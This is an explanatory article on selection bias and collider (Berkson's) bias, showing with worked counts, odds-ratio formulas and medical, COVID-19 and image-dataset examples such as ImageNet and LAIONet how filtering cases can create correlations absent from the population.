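# Selection bias and collider effects as sources of correlations found only in a dataset

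## What is a correlation that exists in a dataset but not in the population?

Selection bias is a distortion in a dataset caused by how its cases were chosen. It is best known for skewing averages. For example, a telephone poll that reaches mostly pensioners will give a misleading estimate of how a country votes. Selection bias can also make two traits correlate in a dataset when they are unrelated in the population the cases came from.

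Suppose a college admits applicants who excel in academics, athletics or both, and that the two abilities are unrelated among applicants. Knowing how fast an applicant runs then doesn't help in guessing her grades. Among admitted students it does help, because a student who is not a strong athlete must have got in on her grades, and a student with weak grades must have got in on her athletics. A survey of the campus would therefore find a negative correlation between the two abilities. The admissions rule produces this entire correlation, though someone who saw only the survey might look for its cause in training schedules or upbringing.

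*W as the Edge of a Wedge* (Price, 2024), a paper on quantum physics, tells this story about a fictional Ivy College and credits it to George Davey Smith. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020), which Davey Smith co-wrote, plots it for a prestigious school, showing almost no correlation in the general population and a strong one among enrolled students. Both versions assume independence in the general population. Assuming independence among applicants is safer, because deciding to apply is already a kind of selection.

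### Population, collection process and selection

The *population* is the full set of cases that someone wants the dataset to be informative about. The *collection process* is everything that determines which cases enter the dataset and in what form. In the campus survey, the population is the applicants and the collection process is the admissions rule. For a dataset that trains an image classifier or a language model, the collection process consists of search queries, filters, annotators (people who write or label the examples) and their instructions. The population depends on the question. If a dean only wants to know about present students, the survey covers her whole population, and no selection has taken place for her purposes.

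The *selection variable* S is 1 for a case that enters the dataset and 0 for one that does not. The *selection probability* s(x,y) is the probability that a case with features x and label y enters. In the college example, X = 1 means that an applicant is an athlete, and Y = 1 means that the applicant is an academic star. The college's rule is then s = 0 for applicants who are neither and s = 1 for everyone else.

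P(Y | X) describes how often Y takes each value among cases in the population with a given X. It now differs from P(Y | X, S=1), which covers only the cases that entered the dataset. For example, academic stars are as common among non-athlete applicants as among all applicants, but they make up 100% of the non-athletes who were admitted.

A survey of the campus yields only P(Y | X, S=1), not P(Y | X). Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, describe the two quantities as "just loosely connected" in principle. They apply this to machine learning, where X is a collection of features, Y is a class, and P(Y | X) is the intended classifier. A population quantity is *recoverable* if one can compute it from the selected data plus stated assumptions or outside data. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that when both X and Y affect entry,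 as at the college, no method can recover P(Y | X) from the selected data alone.

A *dataset-only correlation* is a dependence that holds among the cases with S=1 but not in the population. "Correlation" here means any statistical dependence, linear or not. The *odds ratio* is a convenient measure of dependence between two yes-or-no variables. If a two-by-two table of counts has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the odds ratio is ad/bc, which equals 1 when the variables are independent.

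### Chains, forks and colliders

A *causal graph* helps show where such a dependence comes from. It is a diagram in which points represent variables, arrows represent direct causation, and the arrows never form a loop. Every missing arrow implies an assumption of independence, as Greenland (2020) stresses in *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics*, and this assumption is often strong.

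In a *chain*, X → M → Y, one variable affects another through a third. For example, practice makes runners faster, and faster runners are more likely to make the team, so practice is associated with making the team. If practice affects selection only through speed, then among runners of equal speed, hours of practice don't help predict who made the team. Holding the middle variable fixed, which statisticians call *conditioning* on it, removes the association.

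In a *fork*, X ← C → Y, C is a common cause of X and Y. Suppose rich families pay for both tutors and coaches. Grades and athletic success are then positively correlated among applicants, although neither affects the other. Here too, conditioning on C removes the association, so grades and athletic success are uncorrelated among applicants with the same family income.

A *collider* is a variable on which two or more arrows converge, as in X → S ← Y. Grades and running both cause admission, so admission is a collider. A collider creates no correlation between its causes unless we condition on it, that is, hold its value fixed. Independent causes then generally become dependent, because once we know that the effect occurred, ruling out one cause makes the other more likely. Some special selection rules leave the causes independent. This effect is called *collider bias*, or *Berkson's paradox*.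 *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2023) traces the latter name to a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic who noted the effect in the 1940s. In the usual example, risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can show a negative association in a sample of hospital patients.

Greenland reports that his students at UCLA had no trouble with chains and forks, but that their intuitions about colliders were "backwards". He finds this unsurprising because collider bias is the inverse of the bias they already knew. Conditioning on the common cause in a fork removes a misleading association, whereas conditioning on the common effect in a collider creates one. Controlling for an extra variable as a precaution can therefore introduce bias if that variable is a common effect.

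The general rule for larger graphs is *d-separation*, as stated in *Propensity scores using missingness pattern information* (2019). It applies to every path between two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point. A path is blocked if it contains a non-collider that we have conditioned on, or a collider where we have conditioned on neither the collider nor any of its effects. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the variables we have conditioned on.

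### Why a dataset always holds S=1 fixed

Every number computed from a dataset is a number for S=1, because nobody can tabulate the cases that never entered. An analyst can choose whether to condition on other variables, by sorting the data into groups or adding a variable to a regression, but cannot choose whether to condition on S. Greenland concludes that a realistic causal graph for research on people should always include S, and that if more than one variable affects S, then S is a collider on which the study has already conditioned. He faults most introductions to causal graphs, including those he helped to write, for not emphasising this.

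Early COVID-19 research had this problem. Griffith and colleagues describe a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, in which only two groups got tests: frontline health workers, whatever their symptoms, and members of the public ill enough to need hospital. Here S=1 means that a person was tested. Among people with S=1, health workers will generally appear to have milder disease, because the tested members of the public include no mild cases. A naive reader would conclude that working on a ward protects against severe COVID-19. Such a study would set out to test the opposite hypothesis, that health workers get more severe disease because their work exposes them to more virus.

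S can be an effect of the collider rather than the collider itself. If someone builds a dataset from photographs of people in the college's sweatshirt, most of those people will be admitted students, because wearing the sweatshirt is an effect of admission and good evidence of it. A few will be students' younger brothers. Grades and running will be negatively correlated in this dataset too, though slightly less strongly because of the brothers. Holding an effect of a collider fixed holds the collider approximately fixed. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) models dataset formation in this way, with two independent variables causing a third, which causes S.

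X and Y can also become associated when neither affects selection, if selection depends on a cause of X and on a cause of Y. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins define selection bias as conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. They argue that this structure underlies the many things that epidemiologists call selection bias.

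Greenland thinks that definition is too narrow. If ethnicity affects both who answers a survey and how people vote, the survey will get the vote shares wrong even without a collider. He has a point about the term. But a wrong vote share is a different error from a correlation that doesn't exist in the population, and the second error requires a collider unless effects happen to cancel exactly in the population. Researchers are also more likely to overlook the second error. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, observe that people accept that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but often assume that it has little effect on associations.

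### Chance, confounding and measurement error

In a small sample, unrelated things can correlate by chance. With twenty pairs of independent measurements, a correlation coefficient of 0.2 in either direction is common. With twenty thousand it would be extremely unlikely, because the typical size of a chance correlation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A dataset-only correlation does not shrink as the sample grows, so interviewing ten times as many students on the same campus would give a more precise estimate of the same negative correlation. Bareinboim and colleagues note that selection bias in general remains no matter how many samples one collects.

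In practice, correlations caused by chance and by selection can be hard to tell apart. Griffith and colleagues discuss a study that used data from a British symptom-tracking app and linked ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drug, to self-reported COVID-19. In an early, smaller batch of data, the odds ratio was above four. In a later batch, people on the drugs were about twice as likely to report the disease. Among people who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between the subsets, although an estimate that falls as the sample grows can also look like a chance result.

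Confounding is the bias that a fork produces. The correlation that tutors and coaches create would appear in a random sample of applicants, because it exists among applicants as a whole, but the negative correlation on campus would not. Random sampling from the population removes selection bias but not confounding. Random assignment of a treatment removes confounding, but selection can still bias the result, as in Bareinboim and colleagues' example of a training programme and its effect on earnings. If a coin flip decides who gets the training, training and earnings no longer have a common cause. But if people who earn more are more willing to report their income, the reported incomes will still give a misleading picture of the programme's effect.

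Machine-learning researchers often use *spurious correlation* both for correlations that exist in the population and for those that exist only in a dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls the first kind "world-induced" and the second "sampling-induced", and illustrates them with a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The correlation between a picture's background and its label is world-induced. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the background predicts the label even in a fair sample of bird photographs. A sampling-induced correlation would arise if all the waterbird pictures in one dataset carried a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures did. The signature would then predict the label only in that dataset.

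Measurement error affects what a dataset records about the cases it includes. Hernán defines measurement bias as the bias that arises from data items measured with error. Suppose that interviewers mark an applicant's essay down after admiring her trophies. Trophies and essay marks will be negatively correlated in the dataset even if it covers every applicant, but the correlation would disappear if somebody marked the essays again without knowing about the trophies. In the campus example, marking again changes nothing because the records are accurate. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has separate chapters on confounding, selection bias and measurement bias. *Navigating Shortcuts* classifies measurement errors under sampling, which obscures a useful distinction, since better labels can correct measurement error but correcting selection requires a different set of cases.

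### Shortcuts and annotation artifacts

An *annotation artifact* is a link between a feature and a label that comes from how annotators wrote, chose or labelled the examples. It can arise through selection, when annotators make up sentences to fit a label and reuse the same few words, because they decide which sentences the dataset contains. It can also arise through measurement error, when annotators attach wrong labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example of labelling error, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and the quality of the labels varies with the language of the report.

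A *shortcut* is a decision rule that does well on data collected like the training set but fails on the intended task elsewhere. A classifier that labels pictures by the photographer's signature is using a shortcut. A dataset can contain the correlation between signature and label without any model using that shortcut.

The usual way of testing a model will not reveal that it relies on the signature. Researchers normally train on part of a dataset and report accuracy on the rest. Both parts came through the same collection process, so the signature works equally well in both. Jones and Glocker point out that even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data or on an identically distributed validation set, would still reflect the bias of the dataset. A better learner does not remove this bias, since it only fits P(Y | X, S=1) more closely.

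Griffith and colleagues add that collider bias can improve prediction. A model that predicts COVID-19 test results, built on data from Londoners who were tested, will do well in the north-east of England if the same factors determine who gets tested there. It will do worse at predicting who has the disease in the general population.

Price calls correlations of this kind *counterfactually fragile*, meaning that they do not support claims about what would happen if one of the variables were different. Price's example is Holly, a track star at Ivy College who struggles to get As. Less athletic students at Ivy have better grades, but it does not follow that Holly would have had better grades if she had been less athletic, because the college would have turned her away. The claim about Holly would hold only if Fate had decreed from her birth that Ivy would admit her, since without her running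 she would have needed good grades to get in.

That is a good reason not to advise Holly to give up running. It is a weaker objection to a classifier, which only has to predict, and it also applies to the correlation between grades and coaching, which admissions did not create. The negative correlation between grades and running is real among the students on that campus, and someone who has learned it can use it to make correct predictions there, so we still need to explain what is wrong with learning it.

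## How can choosing examples correlate things that are unrelated?

The college rejected every applicant who was neither an athlete nor an academic star. Most filters only keep some kinds of case more often than others. Whether a correlation appears, how strong it is and whether it is positive or negative depend on the selection probabilities, and we can work this out by counting cases.

### Filtering ten thousand documents

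In a hypothetical population of 10,000 web documents, a fifth are well written (W), a fifth have many links pointing to them (L), and the two features are independent. That gives 400 documents with both features, 1,600 with only W, 1,600 with only L and 6,400 with neither. Knowing that a document is heavily linked doesn't help predict whether it is well written, because 20% of the heavily linked documents are well written and so are 20% of the others.

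Now someone builds a dataset by keeping every document that has at least one of the two features. The filter removes 6,400 documents and leaves 3,600. Among the linked documents, 400 out of 2,000 are well written, which is still 20%. All 1,600 unlinked documents are well written, because the filter keeps an unlinked document only if it is well written. The correlation coefficient between W and L was 0 in the population and is −0.8 in the dataset.

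The filter did not remove a single linked document. It created the correlation entirely by changing the documents that we compare them with.

The same filter creates a stronger correlation when the features are rarer. If a share p of the population has W and a share q has L, the correlation in the dataset is −√((1−p)(1−q)). This is −0.5 when half the population has each feature and −0.99 when 1% has each. When both features are that rare, almost every document in the dataset has exactly one of them.

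A softer filter might keep 90% of the documents with both features, 60% of those with only one and 10% of those with neither. This leaves 360 documents that are both linked and well written, 960 that are only linked, 960 that are only well written and 640 that are neither. In this dataset, about 27% of the linked documents are well written, against 60% of the unlinked ones. The odds ratio is (360 × 640)/(960 × 960) = 0.25, compared with 1 in the population.

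### The odds-ratio rule

Let s11 be the selection probability of a document with both features, s10 that of a document with only W, s01 that of a document with only L, and s00 that of a document with neither. Apart from chance variation, each count in the dataset is the count in the population times the matching probability. If we put these products into the formula for the odds ratio, ad/bc, and separate the counts from the probabilities, we get:

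odds ratio in the dataset = odds ratio in the population × (s11 × s00)/(s10 × s01)

The fraction at the end is the *selection factor*. For the soft filter, it is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.25, which matches the direct count.

The selection factor depends only on the ratios between the four probabilities. A filter ten times as strict, with rates of 0.09, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.01, has the same factor of 0.25. How common W and L are does not change the factor, though it does affect the correlation coefficient.

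*Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) states the rule in logarithms. Suppose the logarithm of the selection probability is the sum of a baseline, a term for each of the two variables, and an interaction term that applies when both are present. The bias in the logarithm of the odds ratio is then exactly the interaction term, so it is zero when there is no interaction.

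The paper extends this result to variables with more than two values and to regressions with several features. The bias in a feature's coefficient equals the interaction between that feature and the outcome in the selection model, and interactions among the features do not add to it. So a filter may combine features in complicated ways without distorting their relationship to a label, as long as the label does not affect how the filter treats them.

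### Filters that create no correlation

A filter that depends on only one of the two features leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Suppose it keeps 90% of well-written documents and 10% of the rest, and ignores links. It leaves 360 documents with both features, 1,440 with only W, 160 with only L and 640 with neither. The share of well-written documents rises from 20% to 69% among both linked and unlinked documents, so W and L are still independent.

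Medical researchers use this property in *case-control studies*, where they pick people with and without a disease and compare their past exposures. They may take nearly every patient and only one healthy person in a thousand, so the sample greatly overstates how common the disease is. But if exposure doesn't affect who gets picked within each group, the odds ratio still matches the population's. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a general condition for recovering the odds ratio from selected data.

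A filter can also depend on both features without creating a dependence between them, provided that its pass rate is the product of a separate rate for each feature. Suppose a document has to pass two separate checks. The first passes 80% of well-written documents and 40% of the others. The second passes all linked documents and half of the unlinked ones. The overall pass rates are then 0.8 for documents with both features, 0.4 for those with only one and 0.2 for those with neither, so the selection factor is (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.4 × 0.4) = 1. In the dataset, a third of the documents are well written, whether or not they are linked.

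Admission is a collider because writing and links both affect whether a document gets in. This is one of the special cases in which conditioning on a collider leaves its causes independent. The two features are correlated among the discarded documents, which number 80, 960, 960 and 5,120, giving an odds ratio of 0.44. In general, if both features affect selection, they can stay independent among the kept documents or among the discarded ones, but not in both groups.

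### When the correlation is positive

Selection can create positive correlations, although people usually illustrate Berkson's paradox with a negative one between two desirable traits. Suppose a spam filter removes most well-written pages with no links, because many are advertising copy, and most badly written pages with many links, because many belong to link farms. It keeps 90% of pages with both good writing and links, 30% of those with only one of these features and 50% of those with neither, so the selection factor is (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.3) = 5. If 20% of pages are well written before filtering, whether or not they have links, then 43% of linked pages in the filtered dataset are well written, against 13% of unlinked ones.

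| Filter | Rates: both, W only, L only, neither | Documents left, in the same order | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 400, 1,600, 1,600, 6,400 | 1 |
| W or L | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 400, 1,600, 1,600, 0 | 0 |
| Soft filter | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 360, 960, 960, 640 | 0.25 |
| Writing only | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 360, 1,440, 160, 640 | 1 |
| Two separate checks | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 320, 640, 640, 1,280 | 1 |
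| Spam filter | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 360, 480, 480, 3,200 | 5 |

Griffith and colleagues' general rule is that the correlation is positive if having both features raises the selection probability by more than the product of their separate effects, and negative if the increase is smaller than that. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) gives a pair of medical examples in which two samples come from the same population. Diabetes and cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) interact positively in their effect on selection into one sample, where the bias is positive, and negatively in the other, where the bias is negative.

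Still, a simple example shows why negative correlations are the familiar ones. Suppose each feature adds a fixed amount to the selection probability, so that a document's chance is a baseline r, plus a if it is well written, plus b if it is linked. Then s11 × s00 − s10 × s01 = r(r+a+b) − (r+a)(r+b) = −ab. When a and b are both positive, this is negative and the selection factor is below 1. So a filter that adds to the selection probability for each of two good qualities will make them negatively correlated. If the filter instead raises the probability for good prose and lowers it for heavy linking, b is negative and the correlation is positive.

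Selection can also hide or reverse a real relationship between features. If well-written documents attracted more links, the population's odds ratio might be 4, and the soft filter would reduce it to 4 × 0.25 = 1. An analyst would then find no relationship between writing quality and links, although there is a strong one. If the population's odds ratio were 2, the same filter would reduce it to 0.5, and the analyst would find a negative relationship instead of a positive one.

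### Filtering by a total score

Many filters use scores rather than yes-or-no features. Suppose each document has a score X for its writing and a score Y for its links. The scores are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The filter keeps documents whose total, X + Y, is above a threshold.

We can find the correlation among the documents the filter keeps by using T = (X+Y)/√2 and D = (X−Y)/√2. These are the total and the difference of the scores, each divided by √2 so that its variance is 1. For normal scores, T and D are independent. The filter depends only on T, so the variance of D is still 1 in the dataset. The variance of T falls to some value v below 1, because the filter removes all the low totals.

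We can now convert back. Since X = (T+D)/√2 and Y = (T−D)/√2, the covariance of X and Y in the dataset is (v−1)/2, and each has a variance of (v+1)/2. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

correlation in the dataset = (v − 1)/(v + 1)

The value of v depends on how strict the filter is. If the filter keeps a share k of the documents, then v = 1 + zm − m². Here z is the cut-off for T, and m is the height of the bell curve at z, divided by k.

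| Documents the filter keeps | v | Correlation between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.36 | −0.47 |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | −0.71 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | −0.82 |

Stricter filters create stronger correlations because they leave documents with nearly equal totals, and when the total is fixed, a higher score for writing means a lower score for links. The selected documents are still better on average, with those in the top 10% averaging about 1.24 standard deviations above the population mean for both writing and links. But within that group, the best-written documents tend to have fewer links.

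The result depends on adding the scores together. If the filter instead requires a document to meet a separate minimum for each score, the scores remain independent however high the minimums are. This is the continuous version of the two separate checks.

The strength of the correlation also depends on how much weight the filter gives each score. If writing counts three times as much as links, the correlation in the top 10% falls from −0.71 to about −0.52, and if links have no weight, it disappears. Schneider (2020), in *Collider bias in economic history research*, makes the same point about using prison records to study how childhood nutrition affected adult height. Height and nutrition may both have raised wages, nutrition by improving skills, and low wages may have pushed people into crime, so a sample of convicts could distort the relationship between nutrition and height. But if nutrition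 had little effect on skills in the nineteenth-century economy, the distortion would be small. Schneider adds that it might be smaller for women than for men, since women's wages probably depended less on their height.

### Berkson's hospital patients

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) brought the problem to the attention of medical researchers. A fourfold table is a two-by-two table of counts. Berkson observed that a laboratory scientist divides animals into groups and then waits to see what happens to them, while someone tabulating hospital records sorts patients after the events have happened, including whatever brought them to hospital. The resulting tables look the same but may need different interpretations.

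His example was diabetes and cholecystitis. Suppose the two are unrelated in the general population and each can put a person in hospital. A person with both diseases is more likely to be admitted than a person with only one, because either disease can lead to admission.

This makes the diseases negatively correlated among patients. Suppose diabetes leads to admission with probability 5%, cholecystitis with 15% and everything else with 2%, all independently. The chance of admission is then 20.9% for people with both diseases, 6.9% for those with only diabetes, 16.7% for those with only cholecystitis and 2% for those with neither. The selection factor is about 0.36. Someone who took the hospital's records at face value would conclude that diabetes protects against cholecystitis.

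The correlation is negative because a patient already admitted for gallbladder disease can't be admitted again for diabetes, so the second disease raises her chance of admission by less than it would have on its own. When the routes to admission are independent, s11 × s00 is always less than s10 × s01. A positive correlation needs something more, such as doctors who would send home a patient with either disease alone but admit one with both.

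Price and Wharton (2023), in *Why Entanglement?*, trace the effect back before Berkson, at least to the economist A. C. Pigou in 1911. It can also arise in samples other than hospital patients. *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's memoir, describes a medical paper that claimed a negative correlation between arteriosclerosis and cancer based on autopsies. The statistician and the physician Willem van der Linden used a simple numerical example to show that differing death risks could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

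### How large is the effect in real data?

Nobody measured the effect for about thirty years after Berkson's paper. Then Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues did so in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (1978), using household surveys that had asked random samples of the general population about their illnesses and use of health services. They could therefore calculate one odds ratio for everyone surveyed and another for those who had been in hospital in the previous six months. Sackett, who had worked on the study, prints two of the comparisons in full in *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979). The share of each group that had been in hospital can be calculated from his counts.

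| People who had been in hospital, out of those in the survey with | Respiratory disease (A) and disease of the bones and organs of movement (B) | Allergic or metabolic disease (A) and fatigue (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 of 17 (29%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Only A | 15 of 207 (7%) | 21 of 136 (15%) |
| Only B | 18 of 184 (10%) | 27 of 127 (21%) |
| Neither | 219 of 2,376 (9%) | 208 of 2,508 (8%) |
| Odds ratio in the community | 1.06 | 1.89 |
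| Odds ratio in hospital | 4.06 | 0.37 |

Respiratory disease and bone disease were almost unrelated in the community (odds ratio 1.06) but strongly related in hospital (odds ratio 4.06). People with only one of the two conditions had been in hospital about as often as people with neither, but people with both had been there roughly three times as often. This gives a selection factor of about 3.8, and multiplying the community odds ratio by it gives the hospital odds ratio, allowing for rounding. For allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue, the selection factor was about 0.19, which turned a positive relationship into a negative one.

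These figures show that the bias can go in either direction in real admissions, but they are poor evidence of its usual size. The second comparison relies on one person with both conditions who had been in hospital. If there had been two, the hospital odds ratio would have been 0.73 instead of 0.37. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.37 runs from 0.05 to 2.8, which includes the community odds ratio of 1.89. The first comparison is more reliable, but it still depends on only five people. Sackett also took both comparisons from a larger set, in which some large differences would arise by chance.

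The effect should also be small in many studies. *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies* (Walter, 1980) shows that the bias may be negligible if the risk factor does not itself cause people to go to hospital. The odds-ratio rule gives the same answer, because the risk factor then does not change the selection probability, either for people with the disease or for people without it, so the selection factor is 1. Berkson's example involved two diseases, both of which can cause admission. The bias would be less of a concern in a study of a disease and, for instance, hair colour.

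COVID-19 research faced the same problem on a much larger scale. Griffith and colleagues examined the UK Biobank, a health study, using linked records for 486,967 participants, of whom 1,410 had data on COVID-19 testing at the time. Of the 2,556 characteristics they checked, 811 were associated with having had a test, including frailty, medication, air pollution, diet and ancestry. Any of the 811 could therefore be correlated with COVID-19 among the people tested but not among the participants as a whole. For collider bias to occur, infection must also affect who gets tested, as it surely did, and the two effects on the chance of being tested must not simply multiply.

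They also asked how easily selection could explain a reported protective effect of smoking. In their scenario, 27% of the general population smokes but only 5% of the sample does, and smoking has no effect on infection. They then varied how strongly infection affected entry to the sample and how much it interacted with smoking. In 40% of the combinations, the odds ratio in the sample was above 2 or below 0.5. An odds ratio of this size is therefore weak evidence that smoking protects anyone when smokers are so underrepresented in the sample. The 40% is not the probability that the reported effect was an artefact, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

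A later study, *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure* (Zhang, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), compared selected samples with the whole population. It used registers covering 3.7 million Danish residents aged 30 or over to study whether people who breathe more polluted air are more likely to die of COVID-19. It measured this with a *hazard ratio*, which compares death rates over time between people with more and less exposure. For a small increase in fine-particle pollution, 0.55 micrograms per cubic metre, the hazard ratio for death from COVID-19 was 1.23 in the whole population. It was 1.08 among the 138,742 people who had tested positive and 1.04 among the 11,270 hospital patients, so a study of only the patients would have found no clear association.

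Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to collider bias, which they describe as moderate, and they found that reweighting the patients moved the estimates back towards 1.23. But some of the difference probably has another explanation. If pollution makes people more likely to catch the virus, it will cause some deaths that way, and a study that starts with infected people will miss this part of the effect even if it is unbiased. Because the two hazard ratios partly measure different effects, the Danish figures are better read as an upper estimate of the bias than as a measurement of it, though they are much more precise than Sackett's.

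### Selection effects without causation

In all these examples, something about a case causes it to enter the dataset, as when a hospital admits people because they are ill. But the odds-ratio rule does not require a causal link. Its derivation only involves multiplying four counts by four probabilities, so the rule holds however those probabilities arise.

Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, illustrates this by comparing the binary digits of π and e position by position. Price assumes that the four possible pairs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, are equally common and that knowing a digit of one number does not help predict the corresponding digit of the other. If we keep only the positions where the two digits are not both 1, then a 1 in either number is always paired with a 0 in the other, and the correlation between the digits is −0.5. This correlation comes from the choice of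 positions, since nothing caused the digits of π and they have no effect on the digits of e.

This rule has the same structure as the college's admissions rule, except that it excludes every position with two ones instead of everyone with neither talent. Price suggests the name *Correlator* for any variable that induces correlations between other variables when we hold it fixed. Colliders are usually Correlators, but the rule about digits is a Correlator and not a collider, because a collider has causes and the rule has none. In an earlier paper, *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), Price accepts that some readers may not want to call the mathematical case "selection", since nobody physically selected anything, but argues that it reveals the logic that the physical cases share.

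For most datasets the distinction has little practical effect. A filter that reads documents and discards some of them is a cause in the ordinary sense, and a causal graph is a good way to find which features influence it. But once we know the selection probabilities, we can calculate the correlation without further causal information. Two filters that discard documents for different reasons will have the same effect on W and L if their four selection probabilities are in the same proportions.

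Price also distinguishes selection that removes existing cases from *preselection*, which prevents cases from existing. His example involves two rare diseases of mice, each caused by a different abnormality in the genes for white hair. No grey mouse gets either disease, so the diseases are correlated among mice in general. A laboratory that breeds only white mice will miss this correlation, and so will one that breeds mice of every colour but whose assistant always picks the white ones. In both laboratories, selection hides the correlation by holding a common cause fixed. Preselection can also create correlations. If a magazine commissions only articles that are well written or certain to attract links, the two features will be negatively correlated among the articles it publishes, even though its editors never rejected a finished article.

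In such cases, part of the population never existed, but might have. Selection bias, for Price, requires at least that correlations in a larger set of cases differ from those in a smaller set picked out of it, and he accepts that some cases in the larger set may be merely possible. This makes it harder to check whether a correlation exists only in the dataset. In the example of the 10,000 documents, we could go back and count the discarded ones. But to say that writing and links would have been independent without the magazine's policy, we have to assume something about articles that nobody wrote.

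## What do curation and filtering add to image and text datasets?

People who build large datasets rarely record selection probabilities, so we usually can't calculate how much selection changed an odds ratio. But we often know what information they used to decide which examples to keep, and this narrows down which correlations their choices could have distorted.

### What the decision to keep an example depends on

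Suppose someone collects photographs to train a classifier that names the animal in a picture. The input X is the photograph and the label Y is the animal.

| The decision depends on | Example | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the example | Keep one photograph in ten at random | Everything, apart from chance | Nothing |
| The input | Drop blurred photographs | How often each label goes with a given photograph | The mix of photographs, and correlations between their features |
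| The label | Keep 50 photographs of each animal | What photographs of each animal look like | How common each animal is, and so what a given photograph suggests |
| Both | Drop photographs that don't seem to match their labels | Nothing, in general | Any relationship between input and label |
| A cause of both | Use photographs from one nature reserve | Relationships within each reserve | The strength of the overall relationship |

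Selecting by the input is fairly harmless because of Bayes' theorem:

P(Y | X, S=1) = P(Y | X) × P(S=1 | X, Y) / P(S=1 | X)

If the label doesn't affect whether a given photograph is selected, the two probabilities of selection are equal and P(Y | X) doesn't change. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives the example of a model that estimates tumour volume from CT scans. If the collectors discard noisy scans, what the model learns from the rest is still valid for the population.

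This guarantee applies to the whole input, but not to each feature separately. Suppose stripes identify zebras perfectly, and sharpness has nothing to do with the animal. If a filter keeps photographs that are striped or sharp and discards the rest, every blurred photograph left in the dataset shows a zebra, so blur now predicts "zebra". A model that recognises stripes badly can use blur to improve its accuracy on the dataset, though a model that recognises them reliably gains nothing from it.

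Selecting photographs by label changes the base rates. Suppose a flash of blue is ten times as common in photographs of kingfishers as in photographs of other animals. If half the photographs in the dataset show kingfishers, 91% of those with a flash of blue show a kingfisher. If only 1% of photographs in the population show kingfishers, 9% of those with a flash of blue do. The odds ratio is the same in both cases, as in a case-control study, so the base rates are easy to correct for if we know how common kingfishers are in the population.

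When people check photographs against their labels, their decision to keep a photograph depends on both the image and the label. If checkers reject photographs of polar bears on grass because they expect snow, snow will predict "polar bear" more strongly in the dataset than in the population. Checking also removes wrong labels, so dataset builders can't simply skip it.

The nature reserve is a common cause of input and label because it affects both the scenery and the animals. Using a single reserve removes the correlation between scenery and animal that exists across reserves. Using only an Arctic station and a savannah park strengthens it. Selecting data by a common cause usually changes a correlation already in the population rather than creating a new one.

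It isn't always obvious whether an image affected the decision to keep it. To tell whether an image causes its annotation, *Causality matters in medical imaging* proposes asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. We can apply the same test to selection by asking whether the checkers would have kept the polar bear picture if someone had edited the grass to be white.

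### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, studied how much it matters whether people see an image before deciding to keep it. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image classifiers for nearly a decade. Its makers gathered candidates through image searches, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look at each one and pick out those that were correctly labelled. Shirali and Hardt built the dataset that might have resulted if nobody had looked at the images.

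Shirali and Hardt started from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million web images with their accompanying text. An image could qualify for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes only if its text contained a name of that class, and 21 million images passed this step. The text also had to resemble the class's name and definition, as measured by CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching ones similar directions. This step keeps advertisements for Puma shoes out of the class "cougar", for which "puma" is another name. They then dropped images that qualified for several classes, images tagged as unsafe and images in which the class name appeared as writing. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

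With every class weighted equally, models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own validation images. When Shirali and Hardt weighted the classes by their frequency in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points, partly because the models did worse on common objects. This second drop is a distortion from selecting by label, since ImageNet has about the same number of images in every class.

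Models may be less accurate on LAIONet because its images are harder to recognise or have worse labels. CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's labels, classified both sets about equally well (a 2% difference). This is limited evidence against that explanation, because LAION's makers had already used CLIP to discard images that did not match their texts, which removed many of the images CLIP finds difficult. Variants of LAIONet provide better evidence. When Shirali and Hardt kept only the 50 images per class whose texts matched best, models that did well on ImageNet still lost 7 to 10 points. When they compared texts with a different model, the drop was 10 to 15 points.

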